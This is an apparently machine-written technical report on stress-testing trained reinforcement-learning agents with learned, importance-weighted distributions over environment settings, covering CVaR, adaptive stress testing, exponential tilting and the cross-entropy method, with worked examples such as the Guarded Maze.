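# Stress-testing a trained agent with a learned distribution over environment settings

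## Why testers change the distribution of environment settings

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Developers usually test a trained agent by running it many times in simulation and averaging its scores. The average can be good even if the agent does very badly under a few environment settings, such as a slippery floor or an unusually heavy load, because ordinary test runs seldom include those settings. Engineers who test driving systems and aircraft collision-avoidance systems have the same problem, and one of their remedies is to change the distribution from which they pick test settings. A program learns from earlier runs which settings the system handles badly and draws those more often, and the testers then correct the results for the change.

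### Episodes and contexts

An episode is one run of the agent from start to finish. At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward, which may be negative. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy changes only during training, so an "agent under test" has a fixed policy.

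The usual mathematical model of this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward rule, the probabilities with which each state and action lead to the next state, and a distribution over starting states. ("Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever came before.)

A single decision process describes one environment, but a tester needs a family of them. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the model that most later work uses. At the start of each episode, the environment fixes a context, which determines the decision process the agent faces until the episode ends. The paper's example is a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device, none of which changes during a visit. Keeping the context separate from the state is tidier than including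 it, because a state with one context never leads to a state with another, and the enlarged process would split into disconnected parts. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives more physical examples, such as the friction in a robot's joints, the payload it carries and the wind around a helicopter.

In symbols, let $c$ be the context and $\tau$ the trajectory, meaning everything that happens in the episode. The probability of the pair splits into two factors:

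$$P(c,\tau) = p(c)\,P^{\pi}_c(\tau)$$

The first factor is the distribution of contexts. The second contains the agent's policy $\pi$ and any randomness that remains once the context is fixed. A tester who controls a simulator's settings can replace only the first factor.

### The Guarded Maze

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates all of this with a benchmark small enough to work through by hand. An agent starts at a random point in the lower part of an 8 × 8 maze and earns 16 points for reaching a fixed target. It loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The short path to the target crosses a zone where there may be a guard who demands a payment from any agent that passes, while the longer path avoids the zone.

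In each episode, the guard is present with probability 0.2. The payment follows an exponential distribution with mean 32, so small payments are common and very large ones are possible. The context consists of whether there is a guard and how much the guard would charge. The numbers 0.2 and 32 are parameters of the distribution from which the context is drawn, not part of the context.

The short path gives a higher return on average. Its expected penalty is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, and Greenberg and colleagues laid out the maze so that an agent taking the detour loses more than that in extra steps. An agent they trained for average return learned to take the short path.

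The tester does not control all the randomness in the maze. Each move has a little random noise added to it, and the starting point varies. This randomness stays in the second factor of the formula. Which randomness to treat as part of the context is partly a matter of choice. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that one could treat a simulation's random seed as its context, which would leave nothing to chance. The survey does not do so, because nobody controls the seed of the real world. Testers have a further reason not to, which is that a seed, as Benjamins and colleagues note, carries no information about the situation it generates. The situations generated by seeds 41 and 42 may have nothing in common, so a program cannot learn where the bad seeds lie. It can learn which values of friction and payment are bad, because an agent that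 performs badly at a payment of 60 will very likely perform badly at 65.

The context can also include events that happen during an episode. In a driving benchmark from the same paper, the agent follows an erratic lead car for 30 seconds, and the lead car takes a random action every 1.5 seconds. Greenberg and colleagues count the whole sequence of 20 actions as the context. This works because the lead car's actions don't depend on the agent, so the simulator can fix the sequence in advance. Each action has a 0.002 probability of being an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes include one.

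The tester controls the context, but the agent may not observe it. In the maze, the agent observes only its own location. It cannot know whether a guard is there until it has committed to a route, so it has to pick one route for all contexts, both harmless and disastrous. Hidden contexts are a common assumption. *When to ASK* (2026) also makes it, and adds that two different contexts can produce the same observation. An agent that does observe the context may adapt to it, but may do so badly. The testing methods are the same in either case, since they need only the tester to know the context.

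### Nominal distribution, sampler and weight

The nominal distribution, $p(c)$, is the distribution of contexts that the tester expects in actual use. In the maze, the guard is present with probability 0.2 and the payment follows an exponential distribution with mean 32. For a real system, someone has to estimate the distribution from data or expert judgement, and every statement about risk depends on it. If guards are actually present half of the time, a failure rate computed for 0.2 does not describe the risk in actual use.

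The sampler, $q(c)$, is the distribution from which the tester actually draws. Nothing forces the two to agree. A tester who wants to see more of the guard might draw contexts with a guard 80% of the time. Out of 100 test episodes about 80 would then have a guard, and anyone who took the raw count of expensive episodes for a failure rate would be badly wrong. The correction is the importance weight,

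$$w(c) = \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

which is the nominal probability of a context divided by its probability under the sampler. A guarded episode gets the weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and an unguarded one 0.8/0.2 = 4. Eighty guarded episodes at a quarter each amount to 20 in 100, which is the nominal rate again. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the same ratio to test a fixed controller, with a vector of starting conditions and uncertain parameters in the place of the context.

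The correction works because the sampler's probabilities cancel. The average of $w(c)f(c)$ over draws from the sampler is the sum of $q(c)\cdot\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}\cdot f(c)$, which reduces to the average of $f$ under the nominal distribution. The weight leaves out the policy and the remaining randomness because they are the same under both distributions. The cancellation requires the sampler to give some probability to every context in which the agent might fail. The equality holds for the average over many repetitions of the test, but a single weighted estimate can be far off if a few episodes have most of the total weight.

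### The tail

An average return would not have told anybody about the danger of the short path. The usual measure for that purpose is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the mean return within the worst fraction $\alpha$. With $q_\alpha$ for the return below which that fraction lies,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\right]$$

Take 100 nominal episodes and $\alpha$ = 0.05: the tail is the five lowest returns, and their mean estimates the CVaR.

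For the maze one can work it out almost exactly. The payment exceeds $x$ with probability $0.2\,e^{-x/32}$, which falls to 5% at $x \approx 44$. Beyond any threshold an exponential payment runs on for another 32 on average, so the mean payment in the worst 5% of episodes is about 76. An agent on the short path therefore has a CVaR below 16 − 76 = −60, before one even subtracts its steps. An agent that reaches the target by the long path cannot score less than 16 − 32 = −16, since the deductions stop at 32. The order of the two routes has turned round. (The sum ignores the noise in the steps, which is small beside a difference of more than 40 points.)

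The word "tail" has two senses. In the definition above it means the worst episodes. It can also mean the worst contexts, which are the fraction of contexts with the lowest return, averaged over the randomness that remains within each context. The two senses nearly coincide for the agent on the short path, because a large payment affects its return far more than anything else does. They differ completely for the agent on the long path, which has the same expected return in every context. It has no bad contexts, but some of its episodes are worse than others because it started far away or slipped. No choice of contexts would make those episodes more frequent.

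### What ordinary testing costs

Suppose now that a tester draws $n$ contexts from the nominal distribution, runs one episode in each and sees no failure. "Failure" can be any event that the tester has defined beforehand, such as a collision or a return below some line. If the true failure rate is $e$, such a clean run has probability $(1-e)^n$. The largest $e$ for which this is still at least 5% is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Solving $(1-e)^n = 0.05$ gives

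$$e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This is the zero-failure case of the binomial bound against which Dietrich and colleagues compare their own method.

With this method, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 episodes. For 99.9% confidence, the tester needs about 69,000. If the agent fails once during testing, 95% confidence requires about 47,000 episodes in total.

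These figures slightly understate how much ordinary testing is needed, because they apply only if no episode fails. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without failing. Even then, the tester gets only an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. To estimate the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, a tester needs to see about 100 failures, which takes about a million episodes if the rate is 1 in 10,000. That many episodes is practical in simulated mazes, but may not be in detailed driving simulators and certainly isn't in physical trials.

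Nearly all of those episodes are uneventful. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* raises this problem. It is a plain-language companion to the work of Dietrich and colleagues, published by DNV, where one of them works. In their cruise-control case, a car has to brake behind another. Engineers had used a simplified model to compute a set of safe starting conditions, but the failures lay in a small region near the edge of that set. Draws spread over the whole set rarely land there.

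How many episodes a different sampler saves depends on whether failures are concentrated in particular contexts. For example, an agent might always fail in one kind of context, which has nominal probability 1 in 10,000, and never fail elsewhere. If a sampler draws that kind of context once in 100 episodes on average, about 300 episodes give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 30,000 under the nominal distribution. Each failure from this sampler gets a weight of 0.01 in the estimate of the nominal failure rate. The 300 is a best case because it excludes the episodes used to learn where to look. Another agent might fail with probability 1 in 10,000 in every context because of chance events within the episode. Its nominal failure rate is the same, but no sampler over contexts will expose its failures any faster. The approach therefore relies on failures clustering in the context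 space, the set of all contexts the tester can choose from.

### Three uses of a learned sampler

People learn such samplers for different purposes. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) divide the testing of a fixed system into three tasks. In falsification, testers search for any example that makes the system fail. In most-likely failure analysis, they search for the failure with the highest probability under the nominal model. In failure probability estimation, they estimate how often the system fails. Falsification does not need a nominal distribution, because one counterexample is enough, however improbable. Estimation needs the nominal distribution, the weights and a sampler that reaches all the important failures. A sampler that settles on the single worst context would therefore be excellent for falsification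 but nearly useless for estimation.

Many of the methods in that survey let an adversary disturb the environment at every step, so the search covers whole sequences of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Choosing only the context is a smaller problem, with a few numbers to set per episode, but the tester cannot make a gust of wind hit at the worst possible moment unless the context includes the timing of gusts.

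The remaining use is training, since an agent that meets hard contexts more often while it learns may handle them better. Greenberg and colleagues designed their sampler for this purpose. Standard methods for training on CVaR learn only from the worst 1% to 5% of each batch of episodes and discard the rest, so filling the batch with difficult contexts helps. In the driving benchmark, their full method reduced the cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines.

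This report is about finding failures and estimating their risk, but training is relevant because researchers built several of the samplers for it. Much of that work also applies to testing. The sampler of Greenberg and colleagues uses only the context and return of each episode, not the internals of the policy, so it works just as well on an agent that has stopped learning. Its task is even easier then, because the contexts in which a fixed agent does badly stay the same, while those for a learning agent change as it improves. The 28% figure doesn't apply to testing, because it measures how good an agent became after a change in training that involved more than the sampler. A tester needs to know how many failures the sampler finds, in a given number of episodes, that nominal draws would have missed.

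## What the sampler should concentrate on

A program needs a definition of "bad" before it can learn to draw bad contexts more often. Researchers have used at least six, which lead to quite different tests of the same agent.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a delivery robot makes 90% of its trips on dry pavement, 9% on wet pavement and 1% on ice. It fails on 1% of dry trips, 10% of wet trips and 50% of icy trips. A delivery earns a return of 1 and a failure earns 0. In 10,000 nominal trips, the robot therefore fails about 90 times on dry pavement, 90 on wet pavement and 50 on ice, for a failure rate of 2.3%. The table shows the share of tests each surface would get from a sampler that hit its target exactly, and how many of those tests would end in failure.

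| Target | Dry | Wet | Icy | Failures per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution | 90% | 9% | 1% | 2 |
| Single worst context | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| Worst 10% of contexts | 0% | 90% | 10% | 14 |
| Worst 10% of episodes | 79% | 15% | 5% | 5 |
| Failure distribution | 39% | 39% | 22% | 15 |
| Most likely failure | tie | tie | 0% | 1 (dry) or 10 (wet) |
| Tilted, η = 5 | 78% | 12% | 10% | 7 |
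| Tilted, η = 10 | 37% | 9% | 54% | 29 |

In the formulas below, $V(c)$ is the agent's mean return in context $c$, $f(c)$ is its probability of failing there, and $\mu$ is its failure rate under the nominal distribution.

### The worst context and the worst tenth

The most extreme target puts every test on the context with the lowest mean return,

$$c^{*} = \arg\min_c V(c)$$

which for the robot is ice. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, considered this target for training agents that adapt to new tasks, and decided against it. It ignores every case but one, and in some problems the worst case is bad whatever the agent does (they mention medical treatments in which a fatal outcome is sometimes unavoidable). A tester has a further reason for doubt. Ice accounts for only 50 of the robot's 230 failures, and a tester who never leaves the ice will not see the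 other 180.

They chose the worst fraction α of tasks instead, ranked by mean return. With contexts in the place of tasks, the target is

$$q(c) = \begin{cases} p(c)/\alpha & \text{if } V(c) \le v_\alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v_\alpha$ is the mean return that cuts off the worst fraction α. Contexts inside the tail keep their nominal proportions. For α = 0.1 the icy and wet trips fill the robot's tail exactly, and wet pavement gets nine tests out of ten. Setting α to 1 gives back the nominal distribution, while shrinking it towards 0 leads to the single worst context.

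*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) is about prediction models rather than agents, but it offers a useful way to interpret this number. The mean performance over the worst fraction α is the lowest mean that any group making up at least α of the population can have. The robot fails on 14% of trips in its worst tenth, so no group of contexts that covers at least a tenth of its trips can have a failure rate above 14%. The paper also does the reverse calculation, which finds the smallest group size for which an acceptable level of performance is guaranteed. For an operator who accepts a 5% failure rate, that size would be about a third of trips. The method is attractive because nobody has to name the groups in advance.

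### Ranking episodes instead of contexts

The CVaR of the Guarded Maze was a mean over bad episodes. The sampler that Greenberg and colleagues built for that maze accordingly aims at the contexts of the worst episodes:

$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\,P(R \le q_\alpha \mid c)}{\alpha}$$

A context now counts in proportion to the probability that it produces a return in the tail, whereas ranking contexts by mean return puts each one entirely inside or outside the tail. If the context determines the return, that probability is 0 or 1 and the two targets coincide. If outcomes are noisy, the targets can disagree completely. Suppose one context always returns 40, and an equally common one returns 100 in 90% of episodes and −100 in the rest. The second context has a mean of 80, so the ranking puts the first at the bottom, even though all the worst episodes come from the second.

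In the robot example, the worst 10% of 10,000 trips is 1,000 trips, but only 230 failed. The other 770 are successes. All successes have a return of 1, so if ties are broken at random, most of those 770 will be trips on dry pavement. This is why dry pavement gets 79% of the tests in the table. With pass-or-fail returns, α has to be no larger than the failure rate to exclude successes, and the tester does not know that rate yet. A finer score, such as how close the robot came to falling, would break the ties meaningfully.

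Ranking contexts has a different drawback, because the tester has to run each context several times to estimate its mean. *No Regrets* (2024) describes a procedure of this kind for trained agents. The tester samples 10,000 solvable levels (a level is a context), runs the agent for 10 episodes on each and picks the α% with the lowest success rate. The tester then runs the agent again on those levels and calculates the reported score from only the second set of runs.

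The second set of episodes is needed because some levels score badly by chance. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) simulated 2,000 levels, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and four episodes. On average, all four episodes will fail on one level in 16, and just one will succeed on four in 16. The lowest-scoring quarter therefore averaged 0.19, although all the levels were equally hard. When the ranking and the score came from separate episodes, the figure was 0.49. Separate episodes correct the score, but luck can still put the wrong levels in the tail. If it does, the new score will tend to be higher than that of the true tail, which has the lowest mean of any set of levels that size.

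### The failure distribution and its peak

The failure distribution answers a more direct question: given that the agent has failed, which context was it probably in? By Bayes' theorem,

$$p(c \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(c)\,f(c)}{\mu}$$

For the robot this gives 0.009/0.023, 0.009/0.023 and 0.005/0.023, or 39%, 39% and 22%. Dry pavement gets as many tests as wet pavement because it produces as many failures. The robot is a tenth as likely to fail on dry pavement but encounters it ten times as often. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, note that this distribution is also ideal for estimating a failure rate, at least when the tester's draw determines the outcome.

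Drawing contexts from the failure distribution would make about 15 of 100 tests fail, more than six times the rate under nominal testing. The rest would succeed because the outcome on each surface still depends on chance.

The most likely failure is the peak of this distribution,

$$\arg\max_c\; p(c)\,f(c)$$

and here dry and wet pavement tie at 0.009. The tie is an accident of the numbers, but it shows how unstable a single answer can be. If the estimated failure probability on dry pavement went up from 1% to 1.1%, a sampler with this target would send every test there. In the survey by Corso and colleagues the formula is a little simpler, because they assume that the tester controls every disturbance. Each sequence of disturbances then either fails or doesn't, and $f$ drops out except as a constraint.

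### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is the best-known method of searching for the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system. They looked for likely failures because in many settings some failure is always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into any vehicle at the last moment, and an engineer learns very little from finding that failure.

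The method trains a second reinforcement-learning agent against the system under test. At each time step this adversary chooses the disturbance $x_t$, for example a gust of wind or an error in a sensor, and it collects the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

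Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing. The miss distance gives the adversary something to improve on before it has found any failure. The log-probabilities over a run sum to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most probable one. A bad crash earns the same bonus as a slight one, so once the adversary can cause a failure, it can increase its reward only by making the failure more likely.

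A version for contexts would make one choice per episode and receive $\log p(c)$ plus the final reward. It would be less precise than the original, because the remaining randomness within the episode would make the same context fail on some runs and pass on others. Lee and colleagues avoid this by giving the adversary control of all the randomness. When the software's internal state is inaccessible, the adversary chooses the random number generator's seeds and can replay them to return to an earlier situation.

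The main criticism is that the search keeps finding the same failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran it on a simulated crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians and asked for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. They then changed the bonus so that it grew with the distance between a new failure and those already found. With the same number of iterations, the search found 15 failures of that type and 10 that exposed two faults in the driving policy that the original search had missed. In 4 of these, a car failed to brake for a pedestrian, and in the other 6, the second car came too close to the first.

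Lipkis and Agogino trace the repetition to the objective. They argue that with enough training, the best results of any search algorithm will be small variations on one optimum, because the objective is to find a maximum. The results can spread out only if the search is imperfect or starts from different places.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, using a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad about once in two million landings. They first ran two billion ordinary simulations to collect 1,000 true failures. After training, 91% of the runs from adaptive stress testing failed, but these came close to only 3% of the true failures. With their own sampler, which aims at the failure distribution, 67% of runs failed and came close to 88% of the true failures. On an F-16 autopilot that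 pulls up to avoid the ground, adaptive stress testing reached only 0.2% of the true failures, even though Delecki and colleagues found no sign of separate failure modes, so the search can evidently be too narrow within one mode as well. They were comparing their own method with a rival, but the direction of the result is what one would expect from adaptive stress testing's objective.

Adaptive stress testing attaches a likelihood to each failure it finds, and Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers may mistake this for a failure probability. This likelihood is typically tiny because it belongs to one exact sequence of disturbances. Similarly, any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of $2^{-100}$, yet every set of 100 tosses produces one such sequence.

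### Tilting the nominal distribution

Apart from the single worst context, all these targets take the nominal distribution on trust. A tester who doubts it may want to know how badly the agent could do if the true distribution were somewhat different. That requires a measure of "somewhat". The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q(c)\log\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

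which is zero if $q$ and $p$ are the same and grows as $q$ moves weight onto contexts that are rare under $p$. As *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) points out, it is not a true distance, because exchanging $q$ and $p$ changes the value. Moving all of the robot's trips onto ice costs log 100, or about 4.6. In the opposite direction the divergence is infinite.

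The tester now looks for the distribution that gives the agent the lowest mean return while its divergence from the nominal one stays within a budget ε. The answer has a simple form:

$$q_\eta(c) = \frac{p(c)\,e^{-\eta V(c)}}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,e^{-\eta V(c')}}$$

This is exponential tilting. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) states the equivalent result for losses and attributes it to Hu and Hong (2013). To derive it, we minimise the mean return plus $1/\eta$ times the divergence. At the minimum, $V(c) + \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$ must have the same value in every context, because otherwise moving a little weight from one context to another would lower the sum. Solving for $q(c)$ gives the formula. A larger budget corresponds to a larger η.

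At η = 5, the tilt multiplies the ratio of icy trips to dry ones by about 12. The divergence from the nominal mix of surfaces is about 0.15, and the robot fails on 7% of the tests. No mix within that divergence of the nominal mix can produce a higher failure rate.

As η grows, the sampler runs more of its tests on ice, with 54% there at η = 10 and 99% at η = 20. Wet pavement never gets more than 13% of the tests, although it produces 39% of the failures, so a tilted sampler is a poor substitute for the failure distribution. This is again because the tester tilts each context by its mean return rather than each episode by its own return. If it tilted episodes instead, the weight of a context would be proportional to $p(c)\,[f(c) + (1-f(c))\,e^{-\eta}]$, and the sampler would converge to the failure distribution as η grows.

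The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the KL divergence is infinite whenever the new distribution puts weight where the nominal one has none. Tilting therefore can't add snow to the robot's tests if the nominal distribution left it out, however large the budget.

### Tilting in training: RAPO

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use tilting to train agents, in a method they call RAPO. They set up several versions of a simulator with different physical parameters, such as mass and friction, and give each version $k$ a prior weight $\rho(k)$. Each version is in effect a context. It receives a score $h_k$, which is the agent's own estimate of how much reward it can still expect from the states that this version leads to. The new weights are

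$$w(k) \propto \rho(k)\,e^{-\beta h_k}$$

and the program adjusts β until the divergence from the prior weights equals a set budget.

Kim and Sreenath's reason for not simply taking the worst case is that choosing the lowest of $m$ equally likely samples amounts to a divergence of log $m$, which exceeds any fixed budget once $m$ is large enough. In a continuous space the divergence is infinite, so a worst case within a finite budget has to be soft.

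RAPO also has a neural network that predicts a separate tilting strength for each state and action, which makes training more pessimistic about what happens next. This network acts within the episode, where a tester who chooses only contexts has no influence.

In the ablation, Kim and Sreenath trained a simulated two-legged walker with the full method, without the reweighting, without the network, and without either. They then scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from half to one and a half times the normal value. Within 10% of normal, the version without reweighting did about as well as the full method. Further out, the full method's returns held steady while those of the reduced versions dropped, most steeply in the version without either component. The ablation tests the network less well than the reweighting, because the version without the network still computed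 a tilting strength, using a numerical search that stopped early. Removing the network therefore compares two ways of finding that strength more than tilting with no tilting.

A tester can apply the same reweighting to a fixed agent, using measured returns as scores instead of the agent's own estimates. But the ablation, like the 28% figure from the driving benchmark, measures a gain from training, not the number of failures found.

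### Matching the target to the question

A developer who only wants to know whether the robot can fail, or how badly, should look for the worst context, where half of the robot's tests will fail. The worst fraction of contexts suits an operator who is responsible for particular customers. A customer who lives on an icy hill faces the robot's worst conditions all winter, and a good average across the city doesn't help them. The choice of α determines how small a group the operator will overlook.

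The worst episodes are the right target when losses matter regardless of their cause, as they do for an insurer, and the return distinguishes severe failures from slight ones. For a general stress test, the failure distribution is the best default because sampling from it gives the tester the failures that users will meet, in the same proportions. The most likely failure is more useful for debugging because it gives an engineer one plausible case to replay, but a list of such cases is not evidence that other kinds of failure are absent.

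Tilting is for testers who distrust the nominal distribution. If ice covered 5% of the robot's trips, and dry pavement correspondingly fewer, the failure rate would rise from 2.3% to 4.3%, and ice would cause 59% of the failures instead of 22%. The divergence between the two distributions is only 0.04, so the 7% bound calculated above already covers this change. Choosing the budget ε still takes judgement, but calculating the divergence for a few feared changes is easier than picking a number directly.

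## The cross-entropy sampler, step by step

A tester who has chosen a target still needs a way to draw from it. The worst 5% of episodes may come mostly from certain contexts, but the tester doesn't know which ones before testing. The cross-entropy method finds them by repeatedly drawing a batch of contexts, running the agent in each, and refitting the sampler to the contexts that produced the worst episodes. Each batch should then contain more bad episodes than the last.

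Reuven Rubinstein developed the method in the late 1990s to estimate very small probabilities in random networks. His first version adjusted the sampler to minimise the variance of the estimate (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005, *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*). He later minimised a cross-entropy instead, which is another name for the KL divergence of the last section. The practical reason was that minimising the variance is generally hard, whereas the cross-entropy problem has a simple explicit solution in several important cases (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013, *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*).

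### From the target to a fitting rule

Take the worst fraction α of episodes as the target, and write $r_\alpha$ for the return that cuts them off under the nominal distribution. Restricting the nominal distribution of contexts and trajectories to this tail gives

$$p_\alpha(c,\tau) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[R \le r_\alpha]\;p(c)\,P^{\pi}_c(\tau)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

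A tester cannot draw from this directly, because the trajectory is outside the tester's control. The tester can only choose a distribution of contexts, and in practice chooses it from a family $q_\phi(c)$ with a few adjustable numbers $\phi$. In the Guarded Maze, $\phi$ consists of the probability of a guard and the mean payment. The best available sampler is then the one whose contexts and trajectories together have the smallest divergence from the tail:

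$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}\left[\log \frac{p_\alpha(c,\tau)}{q_\phi(c)\,P^{\pi}_c(\tau)}\right]$$

Only the term $-\log q_\phi(c)$ depends on $\phi$. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average of $\log q_\phi(c)$ over the tail, which is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\mathbf{1}[R \le r_\alpha]\,\log q_\phi(c)\big]$$

over nominal episodes. Most nominal episodes lie outside the tail and contribute nothing, so it is wasteful to estimate this average from nominal draws. The program draws from its current sampler instead and multiplies each episode by its importance weight $w_i$. For a batch of $N$ episodes, the rule becomes

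$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[R_i \le r_\alpha]\,\log q_\phi(c_i)$$

This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, except that it uses only the bad episodes and counts each of them by its weight.

For an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the logarithm is $-\log m - c/m$. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

$$m_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum w_i c_i}{\sum w_i}$$

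with both sums running over the selected episodes, so the new mean is simply their weighted mean. In the same way, the new probability of a guard is the weighted share of selected episodes that had one. For a Gaussian, the program computes a weighted mean and a weighted variance.

The divergence takes the tail distribution first, so it is infinite if the sampler gives no probability to some part of the tail. The fit therefore favours samplers that cover all of the bad contexts. If the order were reversed, a sampler that covered half of the tail well and missed the other half could still have a small divergence.

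### One round of the method

In the form that Greenberg and colleagues use, each round has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ contexts from the current sampler. In the first round, this is the nominal distribution.
2. Run the agent once in each context and record the return.
3. Compute the importance weight of each context.
4. Find two returns: the one that cuts off the worst α of nominal episodes, and the one that cuts off the worst β of the present batch. Use the higher of the two as the threshold.
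5. Refit the sampler to the weighted contexts of all episodes at or below the threshold.

The derivation uses only the nominal α-quantile, $r_\alpha$, so step 4 needs an explanation. Few episodes in the first batch are bad enough to meet the $r_\alpha$ threshold. A batch of 400 contains about 20 if α is 0.05 and about four if α is 0.01. Four episodes are too few to fit a distribution reliably. A failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes will most likely not appear in the batch, and the sum in the fitting rule is then zero for every $\phi$.

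The batch quantile avoids this problem. Greenberg and colleagues usually set β to 0.2, which gives the program at least 80 episodes out of 400 to fit. These episodes are worse than average, though not yet the real tail, so a sampler fitted to them produces a worse batch, and the worst fifth of that batch is worse still. If each refit exactly matched the worst fifth of the previous batch, the sampler would cover the worst 20% of nominal episodes after one round, 4% after two and 0.8% after three.

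At some point more than a fifth of the batch lies in the nominal tail, so the batch quantile falls below the nominal quantile $r_\alpha$. The program uses the higher of the two, so from then on it fits the sampler to the nominal tail. Without $r_\alpha$, it would go on to fit the worst fifth of that tail, then the worst fifth of that, and so on.

De Boer and colleagues demonstrate the process on a small network with five links of random length. They estimated the probability that the shortest route across it is longer than 2, which is about 1.3 in 100,000. They used batches of 1,000 draws and kept the tenth of each with the longest shortest routes. The threshold rose from 0.575 in the first round through 1.032, 1.502 and 1.917 to 2 in the fifth. A final 100,000 draws from the fitted sampler then estimated the probability with a relative error of 3%, in about 3 seconds. Ordinary simulation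 needed 100 million draws and more than an hour and a half for the same precision. The fitting mainly lengthened the links that mattered. The mean length of the first link rose from 0.25 to 1.69, while that of the third rose only from 0.1 to 0.129.

Five numbers are easy to fit, but estimates can be inaccurate when there are many parameters. Kroese and colleagues tried the method on 80 yes-or-no variables, each with its own probability, and kept 100 draws out of each batch of 10,000. They got an estimate of 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with a stated relative error of 30%, but the true probability was about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. A tester should therefore describe the sampler with few numbers. In their driving benchmark, Greenberg and colleagues used five probabilities, one for each kind of action, to set all 20 of the lead car's actions.

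### The Guarded Maze worked by hand

The maze is simple enough to calculate each step of the method exactly by hand. The numbers below come from the maze's definition, not from the paper's results. They assume a fixed agent that always takes the short path, a return that varies only with the payment, and batches large enough to ignore random variation. The whole batch comes from the sampler, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.2.

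The 5% tail starts at a payment of 32 ln 4 ≈ 44.4, the threshold found in the first section. A higher return means a lower payment, so the higher of the two return thresholds corresponds to the lower of the two payments.

| Round | Sampler (guard probability, mean payment) | Draws in the 5% tail | Payment cutting off the batch's worst 20% | Threshold used | Refitted sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
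| 1 | 0.2, 32 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1, 32 |
| 2 | 1, 32 | 25% | 51.5 | 44.4 | 1, 76.4 |
| 3 | 1, 76.4 | 56% | 122.9 | 44.4 | 1, 76.4 |

In the first round, the worst fifth of the batch consists of exactly those episodes with a guard. Their mean payment is still 32, so the refit changes only the guard probability, from 0.2 to 1. (In a finite batch with slightly fewer guards, the threshold would fall among the unguarded episodes. These all have the same return here, so the rule would select the entire batch and the sampler would barely move until a later batch contained more guards. In the real maze, variation in the number of steps breaks such ties.)

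In the second round every episode has a guard, and a quarter of them have costs above 44.4. That is more than a fifth, so the sampler switches to the nominal threshold. The new mean is 44.4 + 32 = 76.4, as in the first section's CVaR calculation.

In the third round, 56% of draws fall in the tail, up from 5% at the start. The selected payments now average 120.7 because the sampler draws large payments more often. The weights fall as the payment grows, which corrects for this exactly and gives a weighted mean of 76.4, the mean payment in the nominal tail. The sampler has reached a fixed point, so further rounds don't change it.

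The remaining 44% of draws fall outside the tail because an exponential distribution always produces some small payments. No other values of the two parameters give a smaller divergence from the tail, so a closer match requires a different family of distributions.

### How clipped weights move the sampler

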